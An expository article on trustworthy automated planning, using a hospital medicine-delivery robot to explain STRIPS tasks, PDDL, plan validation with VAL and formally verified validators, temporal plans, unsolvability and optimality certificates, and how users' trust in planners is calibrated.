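# Trustworthy automated planning: checking plans and models, and explaining them to users

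## What an automated planner does and what it means to trust one

Automated planning, or AI planning, is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A planner is a program that reads a formal description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that should lead from the situation to the goal. Most planners in research are domain-independent, meaning that the same program can plan parcel deliveries, factory work or a hospital robot's day, because everything specific to the job is in the description. Trustworthy planning is the study of when people have good reason to act on a planner's output.

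### The planning task

Classical planning, the simplest form, assumes that the description gives the initial situation in full, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that a single agent acts, one action at a time. The usual formalism is STRIPS, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver of 1971. In the version that Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, use, a planning task is a tuple

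$$\Pi = \langle V, A, I, G \rangle$$

Here $V$ is a finite set of state variables, each either true or false, and $A$ is a finite set of actions. A state is the set of variables that are true at some moment, and every variable outside the set is false. The initial state $I$ and the goal $G$ are both subsets of $V$. Each action $a$ has a set of preconditions $pre(a)$, a set of add effects $add(a)$, a set of delete effects $del(a)$ and a cost. The action is applicable in a state $s$ if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and applying it gives the successor state

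$$s[a] = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

Applying an action removes the facts it makes false, adds the facts it makes true, and leaves everything else unchanged. Formalisms differ in small ways. For instance, *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) also allows negative preconditions, which require a variable to be false.

The domain model describes the actions, with their conditions and effects. Adding an initial state $I$ and a goal $G$ turns it into a planning task. A plan is valid if its actions can be applied in order, starting from $I$, and the last state contains $G$. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. A task with no valid plan is unsolvable.

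### A robot that delivers medicine

A hospital robot is at the pharmacy and must deliver medicine to a ward. It can take a corridor or a shorter route through a service door, which starts out locked. Five state variables are enough to describe this problem: at-pharmacy, at-ward, has-medicine, door-unlocked and delivered. The initial state is {at-pharmacy} and the goal is {delivered}.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects | Cost |
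|---|---|---|---|---|
| load | at-pharmacy | has-medicine | none | 1 |
| go-corridor | at-pharmacy | at-ward | at-pharmacy | 4 |
| open-door | at-pharmacy | door-unlocked | none | 5 |
| go-door | at-pharmacy, door-unlocked | at-ward | at-pharmacy | 2 |
| unload | at-ward, has-medicine | delivered | has-medicine | 1 |

The best plan is load, go-corridor, unload. It takes the robot from {at-pharmacy} to {at-pharmacy, has-medicine}, then to {at-ward, has-medicine} and finally to {at-ward, delivered}, at a cost of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Driving through the service door costs 2 instead of the corridor's 4, but unlocking the door costs 5, so the plan load, open-door, go-door, unload costs 1 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 9.

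Even this toy example has infinitely many valid plans, since the robot can repeat load any number of times. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) therefore counts only simple plans, which never pass through the same state twice. The robot has five simple plans, with costs 6, 9, 9, 11 and 11. The two cost-11 plans unlock the door but then take the corridor.

No action leads back to the pharmacy, so a robot that sets off without the medicine ends up in a dead end. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) defines a dead end as a state from which no goal state is reachable. Two of the ten states the robot can reach are dead ends. In both, the robot is at the ward with nothing to unload, and the only difference is whether the door behind it is locked.

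A planner searches a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. It looks for a path from the initial state to any state that contains the goal, and an optimal planner finds a path with the lowest cost. The robot's graph is small enough to search by hand, but a task with 100 state variables has about $10^{30}$ conceivable states. A planner therefore builds only the part of the graph it needs, guided by a heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal. The search algorithm A* always continues from the state with the smallest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the plan that A* returns is optimal.

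### Writing the task down in PDDL

Drew McDermott and his colleagues developed the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, in 1998, mainly so that the planners in the first International Planning Competition could all read the same tasks. It has been the standard language since. A task takes up two files. The domain file holds the domain model, and one of the robot's actions looks like this in it:

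```
(:action go-door
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at-pharmacy) (door-unlocked))
  :effect (and (at-ward) (not (at-pharmacy))
               (increase (total-cost) 2)))
```

The line with "not" is the delete effect. The problem file adds the initial state and the goal:

```
(define (problem deliver-medicine)
  (:domain hospital-robot)
  (:init (at-pharmacy) (= (total-cost) 0))
  (:goal (delivered))
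  (:metric minimize (total-cost)))
```

The problem file represents the locked door by leaving door-unlocked out of the initial state, since any fact left out counts as false. If a modeller forgets to include a true fact, the planner therefore treats it as false without warning.

Larger models use action schemas, which *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026) describes as actions with free variables in place of particular objects. In a hospital with 30 rooms, one schema for driving from any room to any other is enough, and the planner fills in the rooms to produce 870 separate actions. This saves a great deal of typing, but a wrong precondition in the schema is repeated in all 870 actions.

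### Three claims

Dold and colleagues list three promises that come with an optimal planner: its plans are correct, no other plan has a lower cost, and any task it reports as unsolvable is unsolvable. For the robot, the first two promises are that the plan load, go-corridor, unload is valid and that no valid plan costs less than 6. If the robot had started at the ward without medicine, the task would have been unsolvable, and the planner should have reported that. Many planners drop the promise of optimality to run faster, and return any valid plan they find.

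Validity is by far the easiest of these to check, because it concerns a single sequence of actions. A validator, a program separate from the planner, can replay load, go-corridor and unload against the model and check the final state. Optimality and unsolvability are claims about every possible sequence, and an outside observer can't tell a search that skipped a branch by mistake from one that found nothing there. To make these claims checkable, a planner has to output a certificate, which is a proof that an independent program can check. Dold and colleagues call plan checking routine but say that certifying optimality is "still in its infancy".

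Some of these errors are also easier to notice than others. Users usually notice an invalid plan when the robot stops, but a false report of unsolvability is likely to go unnoticed. A nurse who reads that no delivery is possible fetches the medicine herself and never sees the plan that the search missed.

### Where the chain from world to user breaks

*Verification and validation meet planning and scheduling* (Orlandini, 2014) describes a system that takes a domain model and a goal, produces a plan, and usually also executes and monitors it. The abstract attributes the difficulty of building such systems and their domain models correctly to the non-deterministic nature of planning problems. The robot's task is deterministic, but many errors are still possible between the hospital and the nurse.

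A plan can fail because the step from the world to the model left something out. In the model, go-corridor has one precondition, at-pharmacy. If a porter parks a bed across the corridor, the robot stops halfway with the medicine on board. The planner made no mistake, because the model doesn't include beds.

The program that reads the PDDL files for the planner can have bugs. Suppose it ignores the delete effect of go-corridor. In the planner's search, the robot is then in both places at once after the drive, so the plan go-corridor, load, unload appears to reach the goal at a cost of 6. The real robot would drive off empty and end up in a dead end. A validator with its own correct PDDL reader would have rejected this plan at load, which is one reason to keep the validator and planner separate.

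The search itself can go wrong. Suppose the heuristic estimates a remaining cost of 5 for the state {at-ward, has-medicine}, where the true remaining cost is 1, and is exact everywhere else. A* then ranks the corridor route at 5 + 5 = 10, so it completes the service-door route first, at a cost of 9, and returns that plan as optimal. The corridor route would actually have cost 5 + 1 = 6. The validator finds no error because the plan is valid and delivers the medicine, but every delivery costs the hospital 50% more than necessary.

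A user may override a correct plan because she misunderstands the task. For example, a nurse who wrongly believes that the service door is unlocked sees the robot heading for the corridor and works out that load, go-door, unload would cost only 4. She overrides the plan and sends the robot to a locked door. Her beliefs about the task make up the user's model, and her objection is sound in that model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) says users need explanations because the plan often comes from a model they cannot inspect.

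### Why a valid plan can fail

The parked bed is the hardest of these cases to rule out, because no proof about the plan can exclude it. Validity is a relation between a plan and a model, and its definition refers only to $pre$, $add$, $del$, $I$ and $G$, not to the hospital itself. A proof of validity shows that the plan reaches the goal if the world behaves as the model does.

That "if" includes several assumptions. Classical planning treats each action as an indivisible step, so the model has no state in which the robot is halfway down the corridor. It assumes that actions have certain effects, so load never drops a bottle, and that the initial state is complete and correct. It also assumes that only the robot's actions change anything, so nobody takes the medicine off its tray on the way. The goal is part of the description too, and delivered becomes true as soon as the robot unloads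 at the ward, whether or not anyone is there to take the medicine.

Adding preconditions cannot fully close the gap, because stating every condition for an action to succeed would take an endless amount of detail. McCarthy's *Circumscription* opens with this difficulty, known as the qualification problem. A rowboat gets someone across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other, and anyone can think of further conditions. A stock example in later work is the driver who, reasonably, starts a car without first looking for a potato in the tailpipe. A robot that had to establish every such condition before moving would never leave the pharmacy, so modellers deliberately leave out the unlikely ones, and a valid plan is always a plan for the normal case.

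How much harm a mismatch does depends on its direction. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* states that, in tasks whose preconditions only ever require variables to be true, a sequence of actions that leads from one state to the goal also does so from any state where everything true in the first state is true, along with more. Suppose someone has already unlocked the service door, but the model's initial state doesn't include this. The plan load, go-corridor, unload still delivers the medicine, but it is no longer optimal, because load, go-door, unload now works at a cost of 4. The opposite error, where a fact holds in the model but not in the hospital, can make the plan invalid.

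### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

If proofs cover only the model, a user still has to decide how far to rely on the system. Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004), which later research on reliance still builds on, defines trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help with her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance, in their terms, is behaviour, in this case whether she lets the robot go. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A nurse may trust the robot but carry the medicine herself because calling it takes longer, or distrust it but use it because the ward is short of staff.

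Trustworthiness is a property of the system and doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it. Lee and See call automation trustworthy when it performs efficiently and reliably. *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations*, a progress report from the EU research project TUPLES on CORDIS, the European Commission's site for research results, lists transparency, explainability, robustness, safety and scalability, and adds that current approaches to planning do not satisfy such properties. That claim is too sweeping, since validators are in routine use, and the project has some reason to overstate the gap it aims to close. The list also mixes robustness and safety, which concern what the robot does, with transparency and explainability, which concern whether the nurse can tell what it does.

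The two kinds of property can conflict. Lee and See point out that reliable performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand, and that users may then do better with a simpler, less capable system. They call automation "trustable" if it helps people judge when to rely on it.

Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

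Three measures describe how well a person's trust fits the system. Calibration is how well trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how precisely trust varies with differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions or situations, or to the machine as a whole. For example, a nurse whose trust is specific relies on the robot's choice of route at night but checks the corridor herself when porters move the beds.

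Trust can be well calibrated on average even when individual decisions are poor. Suppose nine out of ten of the robot's plans work. A nurse who accepts every plan is usually right but never catches a bad one. She would not meet the definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of studies on decisions people make with AI advice. Their definition requires the user to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. They also cite recent evidence that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately, so high ratings from nurses on a questionnaire are weak evidence that they use the robot well.

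Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". This warning is needed because many things besides a system's capability affect trust. In the research they review, more realistic images led people to rely more on a system's cues, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A sharp, animated map of the corridor on the nurse's screen might well raise her trust in the robot, even on a day when a bed is blocking its way.

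## Checking that a plan works

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a validator only has to replay the plan and has nothing to search for. Before each action it checks the preconditions, and after the last one it checks the goal. For the plan load, go-corridor, unload, the replay takes three steps:

| Action | State before | Preconditions | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | {at-pharmacy} | at-pharmacy: true | {at-pharmacy, has-medicine} |
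| go-corridor | {at-pharmacy, has-medicine} | at-pharmacy: true | {at-ward, has-medicine} |
| unload | {at-ward, has-medicine} | at-ward, has-medicine: both true | {at-ward, delivered} |

The final state contains delivered, so the plan is valid. The validator can also add up the costs and confirm the total of 6.

The nurse who believes that the service door is unlocked would prefer the plan load, go-door, unload. The first step, load, succeeds and leads to the state {at-pharmacy, has-medicine}. The second step, go-door, needs both at-pharmacy and door-unlocked, but this state lacks door-unlocked. The validator therefore rejects the plan at this step without checking unload.

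A computer can replay a plan of a thousand actions, one step per action, almost instantly. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, therefore describe a plan as its own certificate, whereas a proof that no plan exists can be exponentially long in the size of the task. The replay works the same way whether a planner, a person or a language model wrote the plan.

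### Actions that take time

The replay becomes harder once actions have durations and can overlap. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, extended PDDL with durative actions, in which the modeller marks when each condition must hold and when each effect occurs. Suppose that each of the robot's actions takes as many minutes as it costs. Driving through the service door then looks like this:

```
(:durative-action go-door
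  :parameters ()
  :duration (= ?duration 2)
  :condition (and (at start (at-pharmacy))
                  (at start (door-unlocked))
                  (over all (door-unlocked)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (at-pharmacy)))
               (at end (at-ward))))
```

Facts change only at the start or the end of an action, so a durative action splits into two instantaneous ones, called snap actions, each with its own preconditions and effects. The "over all" condition, or invariant, belongs to neither snap action and must hold between the two.

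An action needs invariants because another action can interfere partway through. Suppose load runs from minute 0 to minute 1, and go-corridor starts at 0.5. Checking only the start and end of load would find no error, even though the robot drives off while the pharmacist is still filling its tray. An invariant requiring at-pharmacy throughout load rules this out.

Trouble can also arise at a single instant. If open-door runs from 0 to 5 and go-door starts at exactly 5, one action makes door-unlocked true at the very moment the other checks it. Fox and Long forbid this under a rule they call "no moving targets". Two snap actions $a$ and $b$ may occur together only if they are non-interfering, which for simple facts means

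$$pre(a) \cap (add(b) \cup del(b)) = \emptyset, \qquad pre(b) \cap (add(a) \cup del(a)) = \emptyset,$$
$$add(a) \cap del(b) = \emptyset, \qquad add(b) \cap del(a) = \emptyset$$

Wang and Abdulaziz illustrate the danger with two robots that pick up the same block at the same instant. Each robot finds the block in the room, so without the rule both end up holding it. Fox and Long concede that the rule also excludes some combinations of actions that intuitively seem fine. They accept this because the alternative seems to require trying every order in which the simultaneous actions could take effect. Fixing the hospital plan only requires starting go-door slightly later than minute 5.

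Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, put these rules into a compact definition of validity. A plan is a list of triples $\langle a, t, d \rangle$, each with an action, a starting time and a duration. Let $t_0 < \dots < t_n$ be all the times at which some action starts or ends. For each time $t$, let $B_t$ be the set of snap actions that occur at $t$, and let

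$$Inv_t = \{\, inv(a) \mid \langle a, t', d \rangle \text{ is in the plan and } t' < t \le t' + d \,\}$$

The plan is valid if there are states $M_0, \dots, M_{n+1}$ such that $M_0$ is the initial state, $M_{n+1}$ satisfies the goal, and the following hold at every $t_i$:

1. $M_i$ satisfies every invariant in $Inv_{t_i}$.
2. $M_i$ satisfies the preconditions of every snap action in $B_{t_i}$.
3. No two snap actions in $B_{t_i}$ interfere.
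4. $M_{i+1}$ is $M_i$ without everything that the snap actions in $B_{t_i}$ delete, plus everything they add.

In the plan where the robot leaves during loading, the first three time points are 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the start of go-corridor deletes at-pharmacy, which was the only true fact, so $M_2$ is empty. But load runs until 1, so its invariant is in $Inv_1$, and $M_2$ does not satisfy it. If the definition of $Inv_t$ used "$<$" instead of "$\le$", the invariant would not be in $Inv_1$ and the plan would pass.

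This definition states what a valid plan is without describing how to check one. The checking algorithm, check-plan, follows Fox and Long's original account more closely and has two stages:

1. It turns the plan into a timed list of instantaneous actions. For each triple it inserts the start at $t$ and the end at $t + d$. Between every two neighbouring time points within the action's run, it also inserts a dummy action halfway, with the invariant as its precondition and no effects.
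2. It replays the list from the initial state. At each time it returns an error if two actions interfere or a precondition is false, and otherwise updates the state. After the last update it checks the goal.

For the bad loading plan, the dummy actions for load fall at 0.25 and 0.75. The first succeeds, but the second fails because at-pharmacy is false, so check-plan returns an error.

*The Case for Durative Actions* (2011), a commentary on PDDL2.1, argues that two end points and one invariant are not enough to describe an action, because a modeller cannot require a condition over only part of the action or place an effect at an arbitrary moment inside it. Fox and Long answer that the modeller can break the action into smaller ones. The real robot needs the service door unlocked only while it passes through, perhaps in the second minute of the drive. Unless the modeller splits go-door, a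 validator will reject a plan in which the door unlocks thirty seconds after the robot sets off, even though the robot would get through.

### VAL and its tolerance

Most planning competitions have used the same validator, VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (*VAL*, 2004) built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. They argue that a shared validator was useful even for planners with soundness proofs, because each proof depends on its authors' own formulation of what PDDL means.

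When a precondition fails, VAL can report which facts would have to change. For the nurse's plan, the advice would be to make door-unlocked true. If a precondition joins several facts with "and", VAL lists every one that fails, and if it joins them with "or", VAL lists the alternatives. VAL does not work out which actions to add, and the repaired plan can be valid but still poor. Inserting open-door gives the nurse a valid plan with a cost of 9, although the plan using the corridor would have a cost of 6.

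VAL also handles quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery. An invariant on such a quantity must hold at every moment, and looking at the end points is no longer enough. King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* gives this example of a condition to check for all $t$ between 0 and 10:

$$(t^2 - 9t + 14 \ge 0) \;\lor\; (t - 1 > 0 \,\land\, -t + 8 \ge 0)$$

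The first part holds up to $t = 2$ and again from $t = 7$. The second holds after $t = 1$ and up to $t = 8$. They cover the whole interval only when combined, and a validator has to find the roots of the expressions to establish this. Some expressions are too complex for VAL to check. An option lets it assume that the conditions hold and continue, but the plan is then valid only under that assumption.

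Whether VAL accepts a plan can depend on its tolerance parameter, which is 0.01 by default. VAL treats actions whose times are closer together than this as simultaneous. Suppose open-door ends at minute 5 and go-door starts at 5.005. The gap is greater than zero, so the plan is valid by Abdulaziz and Koller's definition. With the default tolerance, VAL treats the two events as simultaneous, finds that they interfere and rejects the plan. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would accept the same plan.

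Abdulaziz and Koller consider this a defect and avoid it by calculating with exact fractions. Fox and Long point out that nobody can synchronise real-world events perfectly, and want planners to keep conflicting events apart. A gap of 0.005 minutes is 0.3 seconds, which may well be too short for a hospital robot to keep to. The minimum gap depends on how precisely the robot can keep time, so it belongs in the model, where a reader can see it. If it is a command-line option instead, changing it can change the verdict on a plan even though the task is the same.

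### Proving a validator correct

A validator adds little trust if it has bugs itself. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found several in VAL. It crashed on 111 of the competition instances they tested. In tasks outside the competition collection, it sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without preconditions. The worst bug made VAL confuse different facts. It allowed an action that required P(OA, OB) when the state contained only P(O, AOB), because both pairs of names form the same string when joined. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. They also found that INVAL, a validator that Patrik Haslum wrote in Common Lisp to follow the definition of PDDL closely, failed to terminate on some tasks with circular type declarations. They reported all of these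 bugs to the validators' bug trackers.

Their alternative is a validator proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover. The user supplies the main steps of a proof and Isabelle fills in the details. A small kernel checks every inference, so an error in the surrounding tools can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

Abdulaziz and Lammich first defined a valid plan mathematically, writing for clarity rather than speed. The definition takes 50 lines, compared with 163 for the corresponding code in INVAL and 224 in VAL, though they call these counts only indicative. They then wrote an efficient algorithm and proved that, for every task and plan, it reports success if and only if the task is well-formed and the plan is valid by the definition. Isabelle generates the executable program from the verified algorithm.

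The theorem removes the need to trust the optimised code, but a person still has to read the definition and judge whether it matches the intended meaning of PDDL. To make mistakes in the definition less likely, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved extra theorems about it, for instance that executing a well-typed plan never produces a malformed state. The Isabelle sources are public, in the archive entry *AI Planning Languages Semantics*.

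Abdulaziz and Koller extended the approach to durative actions and proved that check-plan accepts exactly the plans that satisfy their definition. They compared their validator with VAL on domains from the 2014 competition, using plans from two temporal planners, ITSAT and Temporal Fast Downward. The two validators gave the same verdict in every case. The verified one was consistently slower but never needed more than one second, so speed is hardly a reason to avoid it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2018 bug that let invalid plans through did not show up on competition tasks either, and plans from working planners are a poor test of how a validator handles invalid ones.

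Neither proof covers the parser, which reads the PDDL files. If the parser dropped the delete effect of go-corridor, as the faulty planner did in the earlier example, the verified algorithm would accept the plan go-corridor, load, unload. That verdict would be correct for the task the algorithm received, but not for the one in the files. Abdulaziz and Koller reduce this risk by keeping the parser short and readable. A second validator with a different parser would probably expose such an error.

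### Plans built from subtasks

Hierarchical planners start from a task, such as "deliver the medicine", and break it down into smaller tasks until only actions remain. Barták's *On Trustworthy, Explainable, and Verifiable High-Level Autonomy via Hierarchical Planning* gives two conditions for a valid hierarchical plan. The actions must be executable from the initial state, and the plan must result from decomposing a task according to the domain model.

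For the robot, one rule might decompose "deliver" into load, "get to the ward" and unload, in that order. Two more rules let "get to the ward" become either go-corridor, or open-door followed by go-door. These rules produce only two of the robot's five simple plans. One is load, go-corridor, unload, at a cost of 6. The other is load, open-door, go-door, unload, at a cost of 9. Opening the door before loading would also deliver the medicine at a cost of 9, so a classical validator accepts that plan. A hierarchical validator rejects it because no decomposition yields that order.

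Replaying the actions is enough to check the first condition. Checking the second requires a search, because the list of actions does not show which task each action serves, and the validator has to reconstruct the decomposition, much as a reader works out the grammar of a sentence. When a robot makes two deliveries on one trip, their actions can alternate, and there are up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to divide ten actions between the two deliveries. Some tasks may have no actions, such as "get to the ward" for a robot that is already there.

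Barták treats validation as a special case of plan correction, which looks for the fewest actions to insert or delete to make a plan valid. Plan correction becomes validation when no changes are allowed, and hierarchical planning when it starts from an empty plan and allows insertions. The gap between checking a plan and finding one is therefore much narrower in hierarchical planning than for the classical robot.

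### Plans that carry their own proof

A validator's verdict is separate from the plan, and the robot that receives the plan has to trust that someone ran the check. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, build the check into the plan. They treat a plan $f$ as a function and write

$$\Gamma \vdash \{P\} \leadsto \{Q\} \mid f$$

for the claim that, given the actions in the domain model $\Gamma$, the plan leads from state $P$ to state $Q$. The part in braces is the function's type, comparable to the declaration in a programming language that a function takes a number and returns a word. One rule introduces single actions, another joins plans end to end, and a third, the frame rule, carries along the facts that an action does not touch.

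These rules can be used to derive that the plan load, go-corridor, unload leads from the initial state to one in which delivered is true. No derivation exists for load, go-door, unload, because nothing before go-door makes door-unlocked true. Agda, a programming language and proof checker, would reject this second plan as badly typed before it ran. Hill and colleagues also proved in Agda that the rules are sound with respect to the standard meaning of plans, and they can extract an accepted plan as an executable program for a robot. But the process begins with a translation from PDDL, and a mistake in that translation would produce a sound proof about the wrong task.

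### Correct plans for the wrong corridor

Durations add new ways for a model to be wrong. Suppose load runs from minute 0 to 1, go-corridor runs from 1 to 5, and unload starts at 5.1. This plan is valid, but if the corridor is busy and the drive takes six minutes instead of four, the robot is still between the beds when it is due to unload. Unless it checks where it is, it may set the medicine down in the corridor.

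Someone has to time the robot in the corridor to find out whether the model's driving time is wrong. A second validator would not catch the error, since it would read the same four minutes from the same domain file. A consistency check would not catch it either. Hill and colleagues' logic excludes states in which a fact is both true and false, but a model can be consistent and still have the wrong driving time.

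## Proving that no plan, or no cheaper plan, exists

A second program can check a plan directly, but it can confirm that no plan exists only by repeating the search, unless it is given a certificate. A claim that a plan is optimal also needs a certificate, because it rules out every cheaper plan. For the robot, "6 is the lowest possible cost" means that no plan costs 5 or less.

Such a certificate can be enormous. Deciding whether a planning task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. If every unsolvable task had a short proof that a program could check quickly, PSPACE would equal NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs, and few researchers expect this. In practice, according to Wang and Abdulaziz, certificates of unsolvability or optimality are exponentially long unless they are designed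 very carefully. Some plans are also long (the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves), but most plans of practical interest are short.

### A set of states with no way out

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, prove unsolvability with a set of states $S$ that has three properties:

1. $S$ contains the initial state.
2. $S$ is closed under all actions, so if $s$ is in $S$ and action $a$ is applicable in $s$, then $s[a]$ is also in $S$.
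3. $S$ contains no goal state.

Any sequence of actions starts inside $S$ and can never leave it, so it never reaches the goal.

Suppose the robot starts at the ward without medicine, in the state {at-ward}. Let $S$ be the set of all states in which at-pharmacy, has-medicine and delivered are false. $S$ contains the initial state and no goal state. Four of the five actions need at-pharmacy, and unload needs has-medicine, so no action is applicable in $S$. $S$ is therefore closed, and the task is unsolvable.

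The certificate describes $S$ by a condition instead of listing its states, which can save a great deal of space. Suppose the model also included 30 lamps that the robot could switch on and off from anywhere. The robot could then reach more than a billion states without delivering anything, and a planner that explored states one by one would have to visit them all. The condition on the three facts would stay the same, and the checker would only need to look at each of the 60 new actions once to confirm that it doesn't change these facts.

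If the planner could write the condition as an arbitrary logical formula, checking that $S$ is closed could itself be a hard problem, so the certificates use restricted kinds of formula that keep the check fast. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert added certificates to an existing planner and wrote an independent checker for them. In their experiments, the overhead of producing certificates was "tolerable" and checking them was "practically feasible".

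The whole proof has to rest on a single set of states, which is awkward for planners that rule out different parts of the search for different reasons. In 2018 the same three researchers added a proof system in which each step shows that some set of states is dead, meaning that no plan can pass through it. Later steps can build on earlier ones, and showing that the initial state is dead proves the task unsolvable. According to Dold and colleagues, the two forms of certificate together cover very diverse planning algorithms.

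### Adding the cost

Certificates of optimality came later. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson proposed two kinds in 2023 and named five properties that a good one should have:

- **Soundness:** if the verifier accepts the certificate, the plan is optimal.
- **Completeness:** every optimal plan has a certificate.
- **Efficient generation:** an ordinary planner can produce certificates with at most polynomial overhead.
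- **Efficient verification:** the verifier's running time is polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate.
- **Generality:** many different planning algorithms can produce the certificates efficiently.

One of their proposals rewrites the task so that proving a plan optimal becomes proving the new task unsolvable, but this can make the task exponentially larger. The other extends the 2018 proof system. The extended system is sound and complete, but Mugdan and her colleagues conceded that there was no clear yes or no answer on the other three properties.

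Dold and colleagues keep the idea of a closed set but fill it with pairs $\langle s, c \rangle$, where $s$ is a state and $c$ is the cost of reaching it. A condition $\varphi$, called the invariant, describes the set. To show that no plan costs less than a bound $B$, the certificate needs proofs of three lemmas:

- **Initial state lemma:** $\varphi$ holds for the initial state at cost 0.
- **Inductivity lemma:** if $\varphi$ holds for $\langle s, c \rangle$ and $a$ is applicable in $s$, then $\varphi$ holds for $\langle s[a],\, c + cost(a) \rangle$.
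- **Goal lemma:** if $\varphi$ holds for $\langle s, c \rangle$ and $s$ is a goal state, then $c \ge B$.

For the robot, $B$ is 6, and this invariant is enough:

| If this is true | the cost so far is at least |
|---|---|
| has-medicine | 1 |
| at-ward | 4 |
| at-ward and has-medicine | 5 |
| door-unlocked | 5 |
| delivered | 6 |

The initial state contains only at-pharmacy, so none of the rows applies and the initial state lemma holds. The last row is the goal lemma. For the inductivity lemma, each action has to lead to a state whose cost is high enough:

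| Action | Least cost before | Least cost after | Cost the invariant requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | 0 | 1 | 1 for has-medicine |
| go-corridor, empty | 0 | 4 | 4 for at-ward |
| go-corridor, with medicine | 1 | 5 | 5 for at-ward and has-medicine |
| open-door | 0 | 5 | 5 for door-unlocked |
| go-door | 5, because the door is unlocked | 7 | at most 5 |
| unload | 5, because the robot is at the ward with medicine | 6 | 6 for delivered |

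Costs never fall, so the requirements for facts that an action doesn't change still hold afterwards. The remaining case is applying load in a state where the robot is at both the pharmacy and the ward, which the invariant doesn't exclude. At-ward already requires a cost of at least 4, so the cost after load is at least 5, as required. All three lemmas hold, so no plan costs less than 6.

The row for at-ward and has-medicine together is essential because, without it, the invariant would allow the robot to be at the ward with the medicine at a cost of 4, and unload would then deliver the medicine at a total cost of 5.

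A mistake in the model can undermine this proof even when the plan still works. In the earlier example, someone has already unlocked the service door. If the initial state included door-unlocked, the initial state lemma would fail, because the invariant requires a cost of 5 for an unlocked door and the initial cost is 0.

### Letting a program check the lemmas

Dold and colleagues write the task and the invariant as pseudo-Boolean constraints. These are inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1, with whole-number coefficients:

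$$\sum_i a_i \ell_i \ge A$$

Each $\ell_i$ is a variable $x$ or its negation $\bar{x}$, which equals $1 - x$. The first row of the robot's invariant becomes

$$\overline{\text{has-medicine}} + \text{cost}_{\ge 1} \ge 1$$

At least one of the two terms must be 1, so either the robot has no medicine or the plan's cost so far is at least 1. The encoding stores the cost in binary, so a bound of a million needs only about 20 variables. A second, primed copy of each variable describes the state after an action.

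A proof consists of small steps that each derive a new constraint from earlier ones. A step may add constraints together, or divide one by a whole number and round up. Dividing $2x + 2y \ge 1$ by 2 gives $x + y \ge 1$, since $x$ and $y$ can only be 0 or 1. Another kind of step starts from the opposite of the desired constraint and follows the forced values until two of them conflict. For the unload action, this means assuming that the invariant holds before the action and fails after it. The preconditions force at-ward and has-medicine to be 1, so the cost before the action is at least 5. The action adds 1, so the cost afterwards is at least 6, and the invariant can't fail at that cost.

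Checking such steps requires no knowledge of planning, so an existing proof checker, VeriPB, can check them. In the complete system, the planner outputs a plan and a certificate, a validator such as VAL checks the plan and calculates its cost, and the optimality verifier checks that the certificate proves this cost to be a lower bound. The verifier also has to confirm that the constraints describe the original task, because a valid proof about the wrong constraints would not establish a bound for that task.

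### Making A* write the proof

A* already computes all the information needed for the invariant, so nobody has to devise it by hand. Dold and colleagues show how to record this information during the search. Their examples include the heuristic $h^{\max}$, which ignores delete effects and estimates the cost of making several facts true as the highest cost of any one of them. In the robot's initial state, $h^{\max}$ gives 4 for at-ward and 1 for has-medicine. It therefore gives 4 for the preconditions of unload and a total estimate of 5, one less than the true cost.

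With this heuristic, A* finishes the robot's task with these states in memory:

| State | Cost so far | Estimate | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {at-pharmacy} | 0 | 5 | 5 | expanded |
| {at-pharmacy, has-medicine} | 1 | 5 | 6 | expanded |
| {at-ward, has-medicine} | 5 | 1 | 6 | expanded |
| {at-ward, delivered} | 6 | 0 | 6 | goal reached |
| {at-pharmacy, door-unlocked} | 5 | 3 | 8 | open |
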